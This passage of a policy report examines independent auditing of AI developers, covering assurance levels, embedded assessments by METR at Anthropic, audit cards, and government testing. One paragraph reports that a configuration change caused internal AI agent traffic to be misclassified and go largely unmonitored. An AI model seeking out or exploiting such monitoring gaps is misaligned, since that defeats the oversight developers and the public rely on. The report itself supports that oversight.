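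The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a rule on sensitive information while discussing safety with an evaluator. Outsiders cannot tell which account is closer to the truth without knowing what the researchers shared and which rules OpenAI applied. Either way, employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will probably tell it less. Companies could reduce that uncertainty by agreeing with the evaluator beforehand, in writing, on what staff may discuss.

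### Levels of assurance

Outside evaluations reported in a system card can range from three days of testing through an interface to eleven weeks inside a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and the proposal recommends it as a baseline for all developers of leading models. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. The proposal recommends this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

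METR's autumn work at Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, such as access to private data and interviews with staff, but it covered only one kind of risk and relied on the company's own records.

An assurance level measures how much confidence an audit's findings deserve, not how safe the company is. An AAL-2 audit could establish with some confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. Findings also go out of date, so Brundage and colleagues want each one to come with a list of its assumptions and to expire when those assumptions no longer hold. For example, an audit of the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview would not have covered the stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners in April.

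The main objections are familiar from financial auditing. A company that pays its auditor may look for a lenient one, and audits can turn into box-ticking. Proposed remedies include standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. Another is an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the US body that oversees accounting firms.

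All this would cost money and need many more qualified auditors than exist today. Some contributors to the proposal work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that might do the auditing. They know the work well, but their employers could also benefit from more demand for it. Illinois's compulsory audits, which start in 2028, will give an early indication of whether the supply of auditors can grow without quality falling.

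### Embedded assessments

Some weaknesses are nearly impossible to find from outside. During its three-week pilot at Anthropic in March, METR found that changing one configuration setting caused the company's systems to misclassify traffic from internal AI agents, making that traffic much less likely to be monitored. METR described the flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

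Charnock and colleagues cite this as a reason for embedded assessments, in which evaluators work inside the company. The evaluators would examine at least how the company monitors its internal agents, how it limits what those agents can do, and whether its models are aligned. The company would give them any further information they asked for unless it had a specific reason to refuse, which it would explain to them. Serious problems would go to the board if the company did not resolve them, and the company would publish its response to each report. Bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors already work on site in similar ways.

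Developers have three main objections:

- **Trade secrets.** Evaluators may overhear or see things that have nothing to do with their task. Companies can supervise them, supply their computers and bar them from joining a competitor for a time. Certain senior US bank examiners, for example, cannot take paid work from a bank they supervised for one year.
- **Legal risk.** A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A developer that invites evaluators in may create similar evidence against itself, while one that refuses creates none. As long as the assessments are voluntary, this discourages the more responsible companies.
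- **Staff time.** Few organisations can do this work, so evaluators may have to take people away from pre-deployment testing.

Some of the suggested protections for developers would weaken an evaluation as evidence. Charnock and colleagues mention contracts that let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would also let the company keep a bad finding from being published. Charnock and colleagues are stricter about redaction, and would not allow a right as broad as the one Anthropic had over METR's assessment.

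Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access and was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. The company says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six people on the METR team have company equipment and workspace, but Anthropic can still require redactions. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, pointed out that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat METR's analysis of the redacted data.

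### Audit cards

A much easier proposal is for evaluators to state the conditions under which they worked. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 papers on evaluation and drew up a template with six headings: who the evaluators are, what they evaluated, how, with what access and resources, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Under each heading, evaluators also explain their choices, assumptions and limitations. The information can go in a section of an existing report.

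The researchers then scored 20 reports published between 2023 and early 2025, giving 0 for no information on a point, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a full account. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for selection and payment. Seventeen of the 20 reports had nothing on selection and payment. The joint US and UK reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 averaged about 1.2 overall, compared with 0.89 for OpenAI's card on o1, but the government reports also scored zero on selection and payment.

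These scores measure how much the reports disclose, not how good the tests were. For example, a report that explained why nobody had reviewed the work would get full marks for review. Several of the reports were general technical papers on new models, so it is unsurprising that they omit some of what an auditor would include.

METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic shows how a card could help:

| Heading | Entry for METR's assessment |
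|---|---|
| Evaluators | Staff of a nonprofit, equal to about 2.5 full-time people |
| Subject | Whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated, and how much was due to AI |
| Methods | Benchmark trends, internal data, about fifteen interviews |
| Access and resources | Eleven weeks; scores of unreleased models but no use of the models; Anthropic could decline requests |
| Selection and payment | Invited by Anthropic; no fee; free tokens |
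| Review and communication | METR controlled the conclusions; Anthropic could redact any non-public information |

Someone could read the card in a minute and know what to ask next. It takes little effort to fill in. Some evaluators may object to publishing details about their staff, but the template allows them to combine or anonymise these. More seriously, evaluators fill in their own cards, so readers still have to trust the entries. A card also cannot supply evidence the developer has redacted.

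### Inside reviewers and government testers

Inside reviewers and government testers have seen different kinds of information. In their published work, CAISI and UK AISI mostly test what a model can do. METR learned how quickly one company's models were improving, but it did not ask for or receive permission to try the unreleased ones, according to Brinsa.

| | CAISI and UK AISI, testing before release | METR at Anthropic, autumn 2026 |
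|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Their own tests of the model, some with private questions | Anthropic's benchmark scores and records, and staff interviews |
| Best suited to showing | What the model can do, and how well its safeguards resist attack | How fast models are improving, and whether the company's public account is accurate |
| Main blind spot | How the company uses the model internally | What the unreleased models do when an outsider tests them |
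| What the developer controls | The checkpoint and the date of access | The records, the interviews and the redactions |

Like the government testers, METR depends somewhat on the developer. It took no fee and chose its own methods, but it used free tokens from Anthropic. Adan and colleagues treat credits from a provider as giving an evaluator only partial control of its resources, because the provider can withdraw them at will.

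Governments could reduce the problem of redaction without forcing companies to publish trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full audit reports to boards and, in some cases, to regulators. Anthropic could, for example, let UK AISI read the unredacted METR assessment in confidence and state publicly whether the evidence supports its conclusion. The Commons committee would still not see the data, but it would have a second opinion from people Anthropic did not choose for the original assessment.
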